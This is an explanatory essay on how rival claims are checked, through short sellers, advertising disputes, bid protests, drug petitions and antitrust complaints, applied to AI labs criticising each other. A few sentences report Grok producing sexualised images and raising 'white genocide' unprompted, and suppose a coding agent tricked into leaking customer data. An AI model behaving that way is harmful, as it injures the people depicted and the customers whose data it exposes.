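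Rewards also encouraged employees to expose fraud. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where such fraud is common because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. But 82% of the employees who gave their names said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their jobs change significantly. An engineer at an AI lab may know far more than a rival about a skipped safety test, but also have much more to lose by talking about it.

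### The case against short sellers

Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in a 2020 paper, "Short and Distort", that some short sellers manipulate prices. He studied investors who attacked companies under pseudonyms on Seeking Alpha, a website for investment research. Their targets' share prices tended to fall and then recover, as one would expect if the investors had exaggerated and profited from the temporary drop. An author who can switch pseudonyms has little reputation to protect. The hedge funds that Appel and Fos studied all attacked under their own names, and their targets' share prices didn't recover.

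Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, wrote in a long rebuttal that Mitts had misrepresented facts and that Mitts's own data showed that investors largely saw the pseudonymous articles as correct (Block 2022). He also accused Mitts of obscuring conflicts of interest. Block has his own interest in the dispute, since his business suffers if people think short sellers lie. Other researchers can test the claims about the data without trusting either man. The charge about conflicts of interest, even if true, has no bearing on whether the prices recovered.

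Ahn and colleagues looked for the same pattern in fraud campaigns and found that in a third of them, the target's share price fell and rebounded within five days. These companies did no better in the long run than the other targets, which suggests that a brief rebound is poor evidence of a false accusation. The study also found no systematic signs that short sellers were quickly buying shares back before prices recovered.

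Short sellers can also mislead investors about their own trading. On 1 June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, on 13 counts of securities fraud and acquitted him on four. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California says in *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* that he made at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023 by trading on the price moves his commentary caused.

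In one example, from November 2018, Left recommended buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, then at about $144, and told his followers that they would reach $165 before they fell to $120. Less than two hours later, with the shares at about $150, he sold the positions he had built up beforehand, making a profit of at least $960,000. In another case, he said on television that a company was a fraud and that he had closed only a small part of his bet against it, when he had closed most of it earlier that day.

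The prosecution didn't depend on Left's research being wrong. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* that regulators later scrutinized some of his targets for fraudulent practices. Left insisted after the verdict that "there were no false statements", according to The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*. But readers give a claim more weight when they think the accuser still has money staked on it, so hiding a quick exit from the position misleads them even when the research is sound.

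The dispute was largely about how much Left had to disclose. He warned readers in a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that he already knew he would and should have said so, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. The judge described this as a half-truth in the jury instructions. Block, who objects to the verdict, says the idea comes from a ruling about companies that sell shares to the public and shouldn't apply to a commentator. Left plans to appeal. He has also asked for a mistrial because the jurors used an outdated form and found him guilty on an extra charge that was never part of the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over 'Unusual' Courtroom Error* (2026).

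Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, said in Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* that the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence". Some have responded to the case by telling readers more about their trading plans. Muddy Waters used to say that once it published a report, it intended to start buying back "a substantial majority" of its borrowed shares. After Left's indictment, it added "possibly all". If the law made activists hold their bets for months, they would have more reason to be right. They would also face larger losses if the price rose in the meantime, and might decide not to pursue some real frauds.

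Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, sided with the payments company Wirecard after short sellers and the *Financial Times* raised doubts about its accounts. In February 2019 BaFin banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and it later filed a criminal complaint that named two of the newspaper's journalists. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had counted as cash probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

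BaFin had treated the accusations mainly as a threat to the market, when the more urgent question was whether the cash existed. A government that sees a frontier lab as a national asset might be tempted to dismiss its critics in the same way. Other warnings about companies have met less hostility but still taken years to produce results. Institutional Investor's *The Dark Money Secretly Bankrolling Activist Short Sellers* describes an investor who took allegations about the biomedical company MiMedx to the US Department of Justice. The department charged the company's former chief executive with fraud years later.

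### Which of these pressures apply to a rival lab?

Activist short sellers normally disclose that they have bet against the company. Readers of OpenAI's criticism of Anthropic also know that the two compete, but they don't know what OpenAI hopes to gain from that particular statement, which might be a large customer, a group of researchers or a better price in its next share sale. Left's case suggests that disclosing an interest only in general terms can omit the most important part.

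A short seller also loses money if the target's price rises, but a lab that falsely accuses a competitor has made no such bet. If the accused lab is listed or belongs to a listed company, outsiders can see whether investors react, but the price reflects a safety problem only to the extent that investors expect it to cost the company money.

Short sellers also advertise their track records. Hindenburg Research, for example, listed what had happened to the companies it had accused. In May 2022 it wrote that the chief executive of Singularity Future Technology was a fugitive wanted in China. The board forced him out that August, and the next year the company confirmed that there was a notice for his arrest. A firm may make its record look better than it is, but outsiders can check the entries on its list and look for missing ones. AI labs have less reason to build such a record because their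 income doesn't depend on their accusations.

Short sellers and rival labs both risk legal liability for defamation, but a securities fraud charge is a more remote threat for a lab. Although Left's conviction shows that such charges can apply broadly, a lab that attacks a competitor in an interview usually isn't trading in the competitor's shares. Of the four pressures, a rival lab feels the risk of a defamation suit about as strongly as a short seller does, and the others weakly or hardly at all.

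### Short sellers and the AI labs

In May 2026, as SpaceX prepared to go public, two former OpenAI employees and a group of AI safety nonprofits wrote to prospective investors about the safety record of its AI lab, xAI. According to WIRED, they called the lab a source of "unpriced risks". The former employees were Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, and Page Hedley, a policy adviser who left in 2019. They had founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit with private donors that aims to set safety benchmarks for AI labs.

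The letter made several checkable claims. It pointed out that xAI hadn't published the kind of detailed framework other labs use for the risk of their models helping with cyber attacks. It described how xAI's chatbot, Grok, had brought up "white genocide" unprompted and generated thousands of sexualised images of women and children. At least 37 US attorneys general had written to the company about the images. The letter also cited a *Washington Post* report that xAI had only "two or three" people working on safety in January. It asked SpaceX to tell investors whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, and said that if so, xAI should have to publish a safety and governance plan.

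Much of this was already public. The letter mainly added an explanation of why investors should care. Hedley argued that xAI's record exposed SpaceX to more regulation and litigation than other labs faced. The writers had no inside view of xAI. They acknowledged its recent improvements, including a wider agreement to let the US government test its models before release. They were neither short sellers nor a rival lab, although readers might wonder how far their years at OpenAI had shaped their views.

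SpaceX and xAI didn't immediately respond to WIRED. SpaceX's shares closed 19% higher on their first day of trading in June. Investors may have thought the letter unimportant, or they may have already allowed for xAI's problems when valuing a company that also launches rockets, and the share price doesn't show which.

Some sceptics of the AI listings have left out safety. In June 2026 the business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti made a bearish case in *Fortune* against the share sales that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were then preparing (*The short seller's argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants*, 2026). He cited an estimate that AI companies will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify their spending on computing, and are on course to fall $800 billion short. He added that freely available models were cutting the price of running AI by an estimated 30% to 50% a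 year. Neither point is evidence about how any of the three companies tests its models.

Short sellers have based reports on safety evidence in other industries. In August 2016 Muddy Waters published a report arguing that hackers could interfere with pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical. The evidence came from MedSec, a security research company that stood to share the profits from Muddy Waters' bet against St. Jude's stock. St. Jude sued for defamation, and researchers at the University of Michigan questioned part of the evidence. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that hackers could exploit flaws in the pacemakers' home transmitter, and the manufacturer issued a software fix. The FDA said it knew of no patients harmed by the flaws.

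A short seller could produce a similar report on an AI lab by testing its public models, which requires no inside access. If the tests showed that a widely used coding agent could be tricked into leaking customers' data, the lab might lose business, and a bet against its shares could pay. The financial case is weaker for many of the dangers that most worry AI researchers, because much of the harm would fall on people other than the shareholders. A short seller might also have to pay to keep a bet open for years while the share price rose.

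Poor safety practice can make a lab's shares more valuable. Suppose that skipping a month of tests creates a 5% chance of an accident that would halve the share price, and that launching a month early adds 4% to the company's value. The expected loss is 2.5%, so shareholders gain on average, and a short seller who exposed only the skipped tests might lose money. But if the lab has told investors that it finishes its tests before every launch, the short seller could accuse it of misleading them, and the SEC and shareholders' lawyers know how to pursue that kind of claim.

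## What happens when companies dispute each other's advertising?

In the United States, a company that objects to a rival's advertisement can sue, or it can complain to a body that the advertising industry set up to judge such disputes. Many of the disputed advertisements themselves attack a rival. Comparative advertising sets a product against a rival's, by name or by clear implication, so advertising rules also limit what companies can say about each other when they are selling something.

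### Suing a rival

The Lanham Act of 1946 is the main US trademark law, and one of its sections lets a company sue over false advertising. Only a business whose sales or reputation are at stake can use it; a misled customer can't. Courts word the test slightly differently, but the company suing generally has to show that:

- the advertisement made a false or misleading statement of fact about someone's product or business;
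- it deceived a substantial part of its audience, or was likely to;
- the deception was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought;
- the advertisement or the product crossed state lines;
- the company suing lost sales or goodwill as a result, or probably will.

If an advertising claim is literally false, courts usually presume that it deceived people. If it is true but misleading, the company suing needs evidence of how the audience understood it, typically from a consumer survey.

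The requirement for a statement of fact protects puffery, or vague boasting. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's*, Pizza Hut objected to its competitor's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." A jury found the slogan misleading, and the trial judge ordered Papa John's to stop using it and pay about $468,000. In 2000, a federal appeals court overturned the judgment, holding that the slogan on its own was puffery because buyers could not measure "better."

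But Papa John's had also run advertisements saying that it made its sauce from fresh tomatoes and its dough with filtered water, while Pizza Hut used tomato paste and tap water. The appeals court held that these comparisons gave the slogan a factual meaning. It also held that the jury had enough evidence to find the slogan misleading, because Pizza Hut had shown that the differences didn't make a better pizza. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the slogan affected anyone's choice of pizza.

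By the same reasoning, a lab that calls itself "the most responsible AI company" is probably safe from a lawsuit. But if it also says that its competitors release models without testing whether they can help people make biological weapons, a court could examine that claim.

### From complaint to referral

The advertising industry's own forum for these disputes is the National Advertising Division, founded in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation. It is part of BBB National Programs, a nonprofit independent of the government. Any company, consumer or campaign group can challenge a national advertisement there. The main attraction for challengers is that the advertiser carries the burden of proof. As Food Safety Magazine explains, someone suing in court must show that a claim is false, but a challenger at the Division only has to raise doubts about the evidence for it. The advertiser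 must then produce that evidence, and the Division will recommend dropping the claim if the evidence doesn't support it.

Verizon used this process against T-Mobile, a rival phone company that was promising large savings to customers who switched. One commercial said "Families: Save 20%". The companies disagreed about whether customers would understand that the savings depended on extras such as streaming services as well as the price of the phone plan.

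A challenger begins by paying a fee and listing every claim it disputes, including those the advertisement only implies. Under BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), the largest companies pay $48,000, or $38,400 if they are partners of the organisation. The advertiser then has 15 business days to submit its evidence. It can keep trade secrets from the challenger, but it must show them to the National Advertising Division and give the challenger a summary of the methods and results. The Division ignores any data that the challenger withholds from the advertiser.

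After another round of written arguments and any meetings, the Division has 20 business days to decide. If both sides use all their time, a standard case takes about 14 weeks. A faster track settles simple disputes over a single claim in 20 business days. One advertising lawyer in a discussion published by BakerHostetler, *AD Nauseam NAD Trips and Tricks 2026* (2026), says the faster track saves "months and months" and lets companies challenge new products much sooner.

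In May 2025 the Division recommended that T-Mobile drop its savings claims, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue Certain Comparative Savings Claims* (2025). T-Mobile, which had already reworded the claims to mention streaming, appealed. In August a panel of the National Advertising Review Board, which hears appeals, also ruled against the company.

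T-Mobile changed its advertisements, but a compliance review in October recommended further changes. T-Mobile agreed, then released a version that promised savings of "up to 20%", with a note about "built-in benefits they leave out". Verizon called the changes "superficial, cosmetic tweaks", while T-Mobile said they were substantial and that it had acted in good faith. In January 2026, eight months after the original decision, the board concluded that T-Mobile had failed to comply, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations*.

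The Division can't fine anyone or force a company to take part. If an advertiser refuses to participate or comply, the Division refers the case to a government agency, usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and tells the press. In December 2025, it referred T-Mobile, which had declined to defend a claim about the capacity of its 5G network that AT&T had challenged (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). The FTC then decides for itself whether to act. BBB National Programs says the FTC gives these referrals priority and that companies often cooperate once an FTC lawyer has called.

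The process also limits what the public learns. Cases are confidential until the Division publishes its decision, and the parties agree not to use decisions in their advertising. In late October 2025, AT&T launched a commercial in which the actor Luke Wilson called T-Mobile "the master of breaking promises". The Division said AT&T was misusing the Division's decisions and demanded that the company withdraw the commercial, and AT&T sued. The Division later retracted the demand, saying the commercial didn't break its rules, and AT&T dropped the suit, according to MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*.

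### How often challengers win

Competitors brought 106 of the 143 cases that the National Advertising Division closed in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Outcome of competitors' cases, 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Advertiser supported all the disputed claims | 5 |
| Advertiser supported some claims; others to be changed or dropped | 19 |
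| Disputed claims to be changed or dropped | 41 |
| Closed for administrative reasons | 12 |
| Compliance review, no referral | 19 |
| Compliance review, then referral to government | 4 |
| Referral to government without a compliance review | 6 |

Challengers won at least part of 60 of the 65 cases in the first three rows, or 92%. This rate isn't directly comparable with short sellers' rate of about 30% for fraud allegations, because confirming fraud takes proof, whereas a challenger can win because the advertiser lacks proof for its claim. Companies also choose which cases to pay for, and some advertisers may give up a claim because defending it would cost too much. The 92% is therefore good evidence that challengers find poorly supported claims, but much weaker evidence that the claims were false.

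Compliance is harder to measure. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that "a high percentage" of advertisers take part and follow the recommendations. It reports an average of 12 referrals a year from 2013 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, and calls the drop a positive sign. In 2025, though, the Division made 12 referrals, including two in cases it had started itself. Four of the 24 compliance reviews it closed that year ended in referral. That isn't a compliance rate, because the Division reviews only some advertisers and many of the reviewed cases began in earlier years.

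### When comparison helps buyers

US policy favours truthful attacks of this kind. In a 1979 policy statement, the FTC encouraged advertisers to name their competitors, provided the comparison was clear and didn't deceive. It reasoned that truthful comparisons help people choose and push companies to improve their products and lower prices. It also told industry bodies not to demand stronger evidence for comparative claims than for other claims.

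European law sets more conditions. Under a 2006 EU directive, a comparison must not mislead. It must objectively compare products that serve the same purpose, using features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. The advertiser may not denigrate a competitor, trade on its reputation, confuse buyers about which company is which, or present a product as a copy of a trademarked one. Courts can order the advertiser to quickly prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the advertiser fails to. An advertisement that mocks a competitor but makes a true point would be easier to defend in the United States than in the EU.

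Economists have offered two main reasons why comparisons might inform people. One is that a seller has little reason to mention its own product's weaknesses. Suppose one phone has the better camera and another has the better battery. Each maker will advertise its own strength, and buyers will learn about the weaknesses only if the other maker points them out. In a 2009 model of this by Simon Anderson and Régis Renault, buyers benefit when a small company attacks a larger company whose product is better, because they can choose the product that suits them and the larger company cuts its price. But the larger company can lose more than everyone else gains.

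The other reason depends on the risk of punishment. Francesca Barigozzi, Paolo Garella and Martin Peitz (2009) considered a newcomer whose quality buyers don't know. If it compares itself with an established rival, the rival can sue. A newcomer with a poor product would expect to lose, so buyers can learn something about its quality from its willingness to make the comparison. This matches the earlier finding that opposing sources inform people more reliably when they face serious penalties for misreporting.

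### Painkillers and the price of an attack

In *Push-Me Pull-You*, Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015) measured the effects of such attacks in the US market for non-prescription painkillers. One of them, Jura Liaukonyte, had watched more than 4,000 television advertisements from 2001 to 2005 and recorded which brands each one compared its product with. The researchers combined her records with spending data to build an "attack matrix", which shows how much each brand spent each month on attacking each of the others.

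About two-thirds of this spending targeted Tylenol, the market leader. Advil spent $160 million on advertisements attacking it and Aleve spent $132 million, and both ran such advertisements in all 58 months of the data. Aleve spent about three-quarters of its advertising budget on comparative advertisements, while Tylenol spent only about a fifth.

The researchers couldn't observe the damage directly, so they inferred it from how much the companies spent on attacks. They assumed that a brand keeps paying for attacks until the last dollar spent brings in only a dollar of profit. Part of that profit comes from improving the attacker's own image, and the rest from customers who leave the target. Many of those customers go to other brands or stop buying painkillers, so the target must lose much more than the attacker gains.

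As a simplified example, suppose one of two equal-sized brands spends a dollar attacking the other and earns back 60 cents because the attack improves its own image. The other 40 cents must come from customers who leave the target. If the attacker wins only one in five of those customers, the target must lose about $2 for the attack to be worthwhile.

The estimates for real brands were similar in size. An extra dollar that Advil spent attacking Tylenol reduced Tylenol's profit by about $1.91 (90% confidence interval: $1.33 to $2.35), while an extra dollar of Advil's ordinary advertising reduced it by about five cents. Some estimates for other pairs of brands were much less precise. Brands not involved in an attack usually gained too. For instance, when Aleve spent another dollar attacking Tylenol, Advil's profit rose by about 33 cents.

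Anderson and colleagues also simulated a ban on comparative advertising. Companies spent less on advertising and made more profit, while prices and market shares barely changed. The researchers suggest that companies in most industries avoid these attacks because they recognise that the attacks harm both sides. If OpenAI and Anthropic attacked each other in the same way, Google might gain some of their customers without taking part.

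The study is good evidence that attacks can influence buyers, although its estimate of the damage depends on the assumption that companies choose their budgets well. It doesn't show whether buyers ended up better informed. In the model, an attack lowers the target's "perceived quality" in the same way whether buyers learned of a real side effect or believed a misleading comparison. The study leaves the informational role of comparisons to future work. It also notes that painkillers are a mature market with familiar brands, and that comparisons may be more useful where products are new and change quickly, as AI models do.

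### The Super Bowl dispute

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT and its cheapest paid plan in the United States. The next month, Anthropic released four commercials, one intended for the Super Bowl, in which actors play chatbots that answer personal questions and then give sales pitches. In one, a man asks how to communicate better with his mother, and the chatbot ends up advertising a dating site for meeting older women. Each commercial ends with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude," according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Criticizes OpenAI Ad Strategy in Super Bowl Campaign* (2026).

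Sam Altman called Anthropic's campaign "clearly dishonest" and said that OpenAI would "obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them". Viewers could take several messages from the commercials, and whether he was right depends on which one they took.

| What a viewer might conclude | OpenAI's stated policy | Support for the message |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots will carry advertising | It would test advertisements in ChatGPT | Strong |
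| The advertisements will reflect what users are discussing | It would match them to the current conversation, and users could turn off personalisation | Fairly strong |
| The chatbot will slip sales pitches into its advice | It would label advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence answers | Contradicted by the policy |
| Advertisers will see private conversations | It would keep conversations private from advertisers and not sell users' data | Contradicted by the policy |

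In *OpenAI's Sam Altman Criticizes Anthropic over Claude Advertising Campaign*, Roche (2026) took the commercials to imply that competitors would use people's personal information for marketing. This interpretation falls between the second and fourth rows. Matching an advertisement to a conversation uses what the person has said, even if the advertiser never sees it.

Anthropic could defend the commercials by saying that they don't name OpenAI, that the closing line is true, and that nobody would mistake an actor's abrupt sales pitch for a factual account of ChatGPT. It could call them satire about where advertising in chatbots might lead. Anthropic said it was keeping Claude free of advertising because people's conversations with it are often personal, so advertisements would feel "incongruous" and often "inappropriate".

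OpenAI could answer that it had just announced advertising in the best-known chatbot, so many viewers would know which company Anthropic meant. The commercials show almost exactly what OpenAI's policy rules out, and most viewers wouldn't have read the policy. OpenAI could also argue, borrowing from the pizza case, that "Ads are coming to AI" is a factual statement that could lead people to take a sketch about a rude chatbot as a forecast, even if the sketch alone may be harmless exaggeration.

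OpenAI would probably have struggled in court. The commercials contain no obvious literal falsehood about ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have needed a survey showing that a substantial share of viewers believed the third or fourth message. It would also have had to show that this belief was likely to affect which chatbot people used, and that the effect had harmed OpenAI or was likely to harm it.

The Division would have been a better forum for OpenAI, because Anthropic would have had to show either that the commercials didn't imply those messages or that it had evidence for them. Humour wouldn't have settled the matter. In its 2024 report, the Division approves of companies that used humour to point out that services differ, as long as they didn't convey a misleading message about superiority.

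OpenAI's policy was also only a promise, and Anthropic was entitled to doubt it. The test began on 9 February, the day after the game, and researchers could then check whether paid messages appeared inside answers. Finding out whether advertisers had subtly influenced the answers would have been much harder. The campaign created a similar test for Anthropic, which had promised that Claude's users would see no advertisements or sponsored links and that paid product placements wouldn't influence its answers. Anthropic allowed itself to change the policy if it explained why.

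Altman's reply would have been harder to challenge than the commercials. The Division covers paid commercial messages and claims on a company's own website, and an executive's social media post is usually neither. He also called Anthropic "authoritarian", which is an opinion. The same would go for his interview remark about Anthropic's "fear-based marketing".

### Which safety claims could a rival challenge?

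OpenAI doesn't appear to have formally challenged the campaign, though the Division's confidentiality rules could hide an undecided case. The Division's list of cases closed in 2025 includes no challenge by one frontier lab against another. The Division itself opened the AI cases on the list.

These cases show the kind of evidence the Division asks for. Microsoft used a study to support a claim that its Copilot assistant made people more productive. The Division found that the study showed only that people felt more productive, and recommended that Microsoft change the claim. It also objected to how Apple promoted iPhone 16 AI features that weren't yet available. In *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*, the advertising lawyer Mon draws the lesson that companies must separate existing features from planned ones. *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) reports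 that by June 2026 the Division had taken up its fourth AI inquiry in 12 months, about an AI system for detecting falls.

A rival lab could try the same approach with safety claims. The Division defines advertising broadly, and has included a company's web page about its COVID policies and statements on a site aimed mainly at investors, according to the advertisers' trade association (ANA, 2024). If a lab's product page said that outside experts had tested a model for dangerous capabilities before release, a competitor could challenge the claim without inside knowledge. The lab would then have to produce its test records or risk a referral to the FTC, which can also pursue deceptive claims on its own. The Division could see confidential details that the rival couldn't, which would help with one of the main obstacles to checking accusations about internal conduct.

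The Division would still not review some complaints about AI safety. It turns away complaints that are too technical for it to analyse, which might include a dispute about how well a lab tested its model. It doesn't handle political or issue advertising, which could exclude a campaign about the dangers of AI or the need for regulation. It also can't examine conduct that a company never advertised, such as how staff use an unreleased model. A lab that publishes precise claims about its testing therefore gives its rivals more to challenge than one that only says it takes safety seriously.

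## What do regulators and courts learn when a competitor complains?

A court can order a company to hand over its emails and punish it if it refuses, whereas the company can ignore a rival's press release. In the United States, a lawsuit that survives the defendant's early attempts to dismiss it normally goes through discovery, in which each side can make the other produce documents and answer questions under oath. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can demand records from a company it is investigating and fine it up to 1% of its yearly turnover for a misleading answer.

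A company that only suspects a rival of wrongdoing can complain to a court or regulator, which can use its legal powers to obtain evidence the company never had. This could make up for rivals' biggest weakness as critics, which is that they seldom see inside each other's companies. But answering a complaint takes time and money even if the accused company has done nothing wrong, so a rival may gain from a complaint that has no merit. Federal contracting, drug regulation and competition law have each dealt with this problem for decades, with very different results.

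### Losing bidders

When a US federal agency awards a contract, a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The bidder typically argues that the agency departed from its own criteria, for instance by marking down one bid for a weakness it overlooked in another. The bidder usually has 10 days to file after learning of the problem. If it files soon enough after the award, the agency normally must pause the contract until GAO decides.

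The agency then has 30 days to produce the relevant records. The protester's outside lawyers can read them, including confidential parts of the winning bid, under an order that forbids them to share those parts with their client. They can add any new problems they find to the protest. The protest can therefore draw on a competitor's confidential bid, even if the company knew little more than its own scores when it filed.

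In the fiscal year ending September 2025, companies filed 1,688 cases. GAO ruled on the merits of 380 and sustained 53, or 14%, according to Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*. But protesters got some form of relief in 52% of cases, according to the law firm Bradley (2025). This figure includes cases in which the agency voluntarily took action before GAO ruled, perhaps by agreeing to score the bids again. GAO closed 1,737 cases that year, so roughly 900 brought some relief, about 850 of them through voluntary agency action.

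The share of protests with merit probably lies between 14% and 52%. Agencies tend to give way when they expect to lose, which leaves GAO to decide the cases where the agency has a better defence, so 14% is too low. But an agency may also redo an evaluation it thinks was sound, just to avoid a long dispute, so 52% may be too high. A protester that gets relief may still not win the contract, because the agency can score the bids again and choose the same company. The figures also depend on how many bidders protest the same purchase. In fiscal 2023, when a single large procurement produced many of the cases, GAO sustained 188 protests, 31% of those it decided.

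Critics have long complained that losing bidders protest too readily. Congress's defence bill for 2026 included a "loser pays" provision that would penalise some companies for unsuccessful protests. In Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), three lawyers from Covington & Burling argued that GAO's figures show no wave of frivolous cases. Their firm works for government contractors, so it has an interest in keeping protests cheap, but other evidence supports them. Filings have fallen 39% since 2016, and a 2018 study by the RAND Corporation found that companies protested fewer than 0.3% of Defense Department contracts. The latest fall is weak evidence of restraint by bidders, though, because Covington (2025) attributed it mostly to the government awarding fewer contracts.

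Like the National Advertising Division, which can only recommend that a company change an advertisement, GAO can only recommend a remedy. But GAO must tell Congress about any agency that doesn't fully comply, and it had none to report in fiscal 2026. It also met its deadline for every protest, though it extended the usual 100 days by up to 43 days in 249 cases because of a government shutdown.

A bid protest challenges a government decision, and the agency has to document how it made that decision, so there is a record to examine. A complaint about an AI lab would often lack this advantage. A lab that skipped a safety test, for example, might have no document explaining why.

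### Brand-name drugs and their copies

Generic drugs are cheaper copies that other companies can sell once the original's patents and other legal protections no longer block them. The US FDA must approve each one, and anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking it to refuse or to require more tests. The original's maker knows the drug better than almost anyone, so it might notice that the standard tests would miss a difference in how patients absorb a copy. It also stands to lose most of its sales within months of the copy's arrival.

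Law professor Michael Carrier and Daryl Wander found that the FDA denied 81% of the petitions that brand-name companies filed against generics between 2001 and 2010. Carrier and Carl Minniti then studied petitions from 2011 to 2015 that targeted pending applications for generics and similar products. Brand-name companies filed 92% of these petitions, and the FDA denied 92% of the petitions overall. About 39% arrived within six months of a patent or other protection expiring, and the FDA denied almost all of those.

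A denial doesn't prove that a petition was false or insincere. The FDA now has to answer within 150 days, and it has sometimes denied a petition because it hadn't finished reviewing the generic. The timing of a petition is stronger evidence of its motive. A company worried about patients would have reason to speak up as soon as it understood the problem, whereas one protecting its sales would do best to wait until a competitor was about to enter the market. Some late petitions may still be honest, since the FDA keeps generic applications confidential and the brand-name company may not know exactly what it is objecting to.

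A drug maker can gain from filing a petition to delay a generic even if the petition will almost certainly fail. Suppose a drug earns $2 million a day in profit, an invented figure, and its maker will lose that profit when the generic arrives. If a petition has a 5% chance, also invented, of delaying the generic by 60 days, it is worth $6 million on average. Lawyers and scientific consultants can prepare the petition for far less.

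Congress tried to remove the reward in 2007 by telling the FDA not to delay a generic because of a petition unless the delay was necessary to protect public health. It also required petitioners to certify when they had learned of the facts they relied on. The FDA has since reported few delays to Congress. Carrier and Minniti were less sure the problem had gone away, because the FDA sometimes denied a petition at about the same time as it approved the generic, which suggested that it was still dealing with the petition first.

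Punishing a company after it has made abusive filings has proved difficult. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission sued Shire ViroPharma, alleging that it had made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three lawsuits to keep generic versions of its antibiotic Vancocin off the market, costing patients and other buyers hundreds of millions of dollars. The FDA had approved the generics in 2012. The courts threw out the case without deciding whether the filings were abusive, because the law the Commission used covers only violations that are happening or about to happen.

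### Complaints about market power

Competitors also complain to the authorities that enforce antitrust law, which limits how companies can use market power. They are often well placed to notice an abuse because they are its victims. But antitrust law exists to protect competition, and a company losing customers to a better product has the same motive to complain as one losing them to unfair tactics.

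In a 2004 paper on the strategic abuse of antitrust law, the economists Preston McAfee and Nicholas Vakkur described seven uses of a lawsuit that have little to do with stopping a violation, including extracting money from a successful rival, renegotiating a contract and fending off a hostile takeover. They illustrated these with individual cases, which are good evidence that companies do such things but don't show how often.

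McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon (2008) later modeled the trade-off. Companies are more likely than the government to know about a violation, but they are also more likely to sue for strategic reasons. In their model, letting companies sue as well as the government always leaves society better off if courts are accurate enough. Otherwise, it helps only when the government is poor at litigation. They also suggest an alternative in which only the government sues, and a company pays a fee to start the case. With the right fee, companies would report what they know but wouldn't gain from a baseless complaint.

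The European Commission's Google Shopping case shows that a competitor's complaint can work, though very slowly. Shivaun and Adam Raff, a British couple who ran a price comparison site called Foundem, complained to the Commission in November 2009. Their site had fallen in Google's search results, and they suspected Google of favouring its own comparison service. They could see where their site appeared and how many visitors it was losing, but as outsiders they couldn't see how Google had designed its rankings or what its staff had intended.

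The Commission could get much closer to an answer because it gathered internal documents and about 1.7 billion real search queries. In June 2017 it found that Google had placed its own service prominently while demoting competing ones, and it fined Google €2.42 billion. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. Google appealed twice and lost both times, the second in September 2024, almost 15 years after the complaint by Foundem, which had shut down in 2016.

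Microsoft, whose search engine competes with Google's, owned one of the complainants and helped to fund a group that campaigned against Google. In 2016 Microsoft and Google agreed to withdraw their regulatory complaints against each other, but the Commission continued its own investigation. An authority that has its own evidence can proceed without the complainant. A private lawsuit, by contrast, usually ends when the two companies settle, even if the public might have learned something from a trial.

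Authorities can also reach different conclusions about similar complaints. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether Google's search results unfairly favoured its own services and closed that part of its inquiry in January 2013 without bringing a case. It thought Google had mostly been trying to improve its product. An authority's finding depends partly on the law it applies, and the FTC's decision doesn't make the complaints dishonest.

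### How the law treats abusive complaints

American law gives rivals wide freedom to ask the government to act against each other under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In *Noerr*, railroads had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and legislators against the trucking industry, and much of the campaign appeared to come from independent groups. The truckers sued under antitrust law. The Court ruled for the railroads in 1961, reasoning that people have a right to petition their government even if they hope to destroy a competitor.

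The protection doesn't cover a "sham", meaning a petition whose real purpose is to hurt the rival through the process itself. In 1993 the Supreme Court set out a strict test for a single lawsuit:

- The suit must be objectively baseless, so that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
- Only then does a court consider motive, and ask whether the company was trying to use the proceedings, rather than their result, to interfere with its competitor's business.

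A company that files a plausible case out of pure malice is still protected, because the test deliberately ignores motive until the complaint has failed on its merits. A careful reader would treat a lab's accusation in much the same way. Some courts are stricter about a long series of complaints, and ask whether the company filed them without caring if they had merit. But in 1994 a federal appeals court refused to call 29 lawsuits a sham when 15 of them had succeeded. Courts also tolerate false statements less in legal proceedings than in political campaigns.

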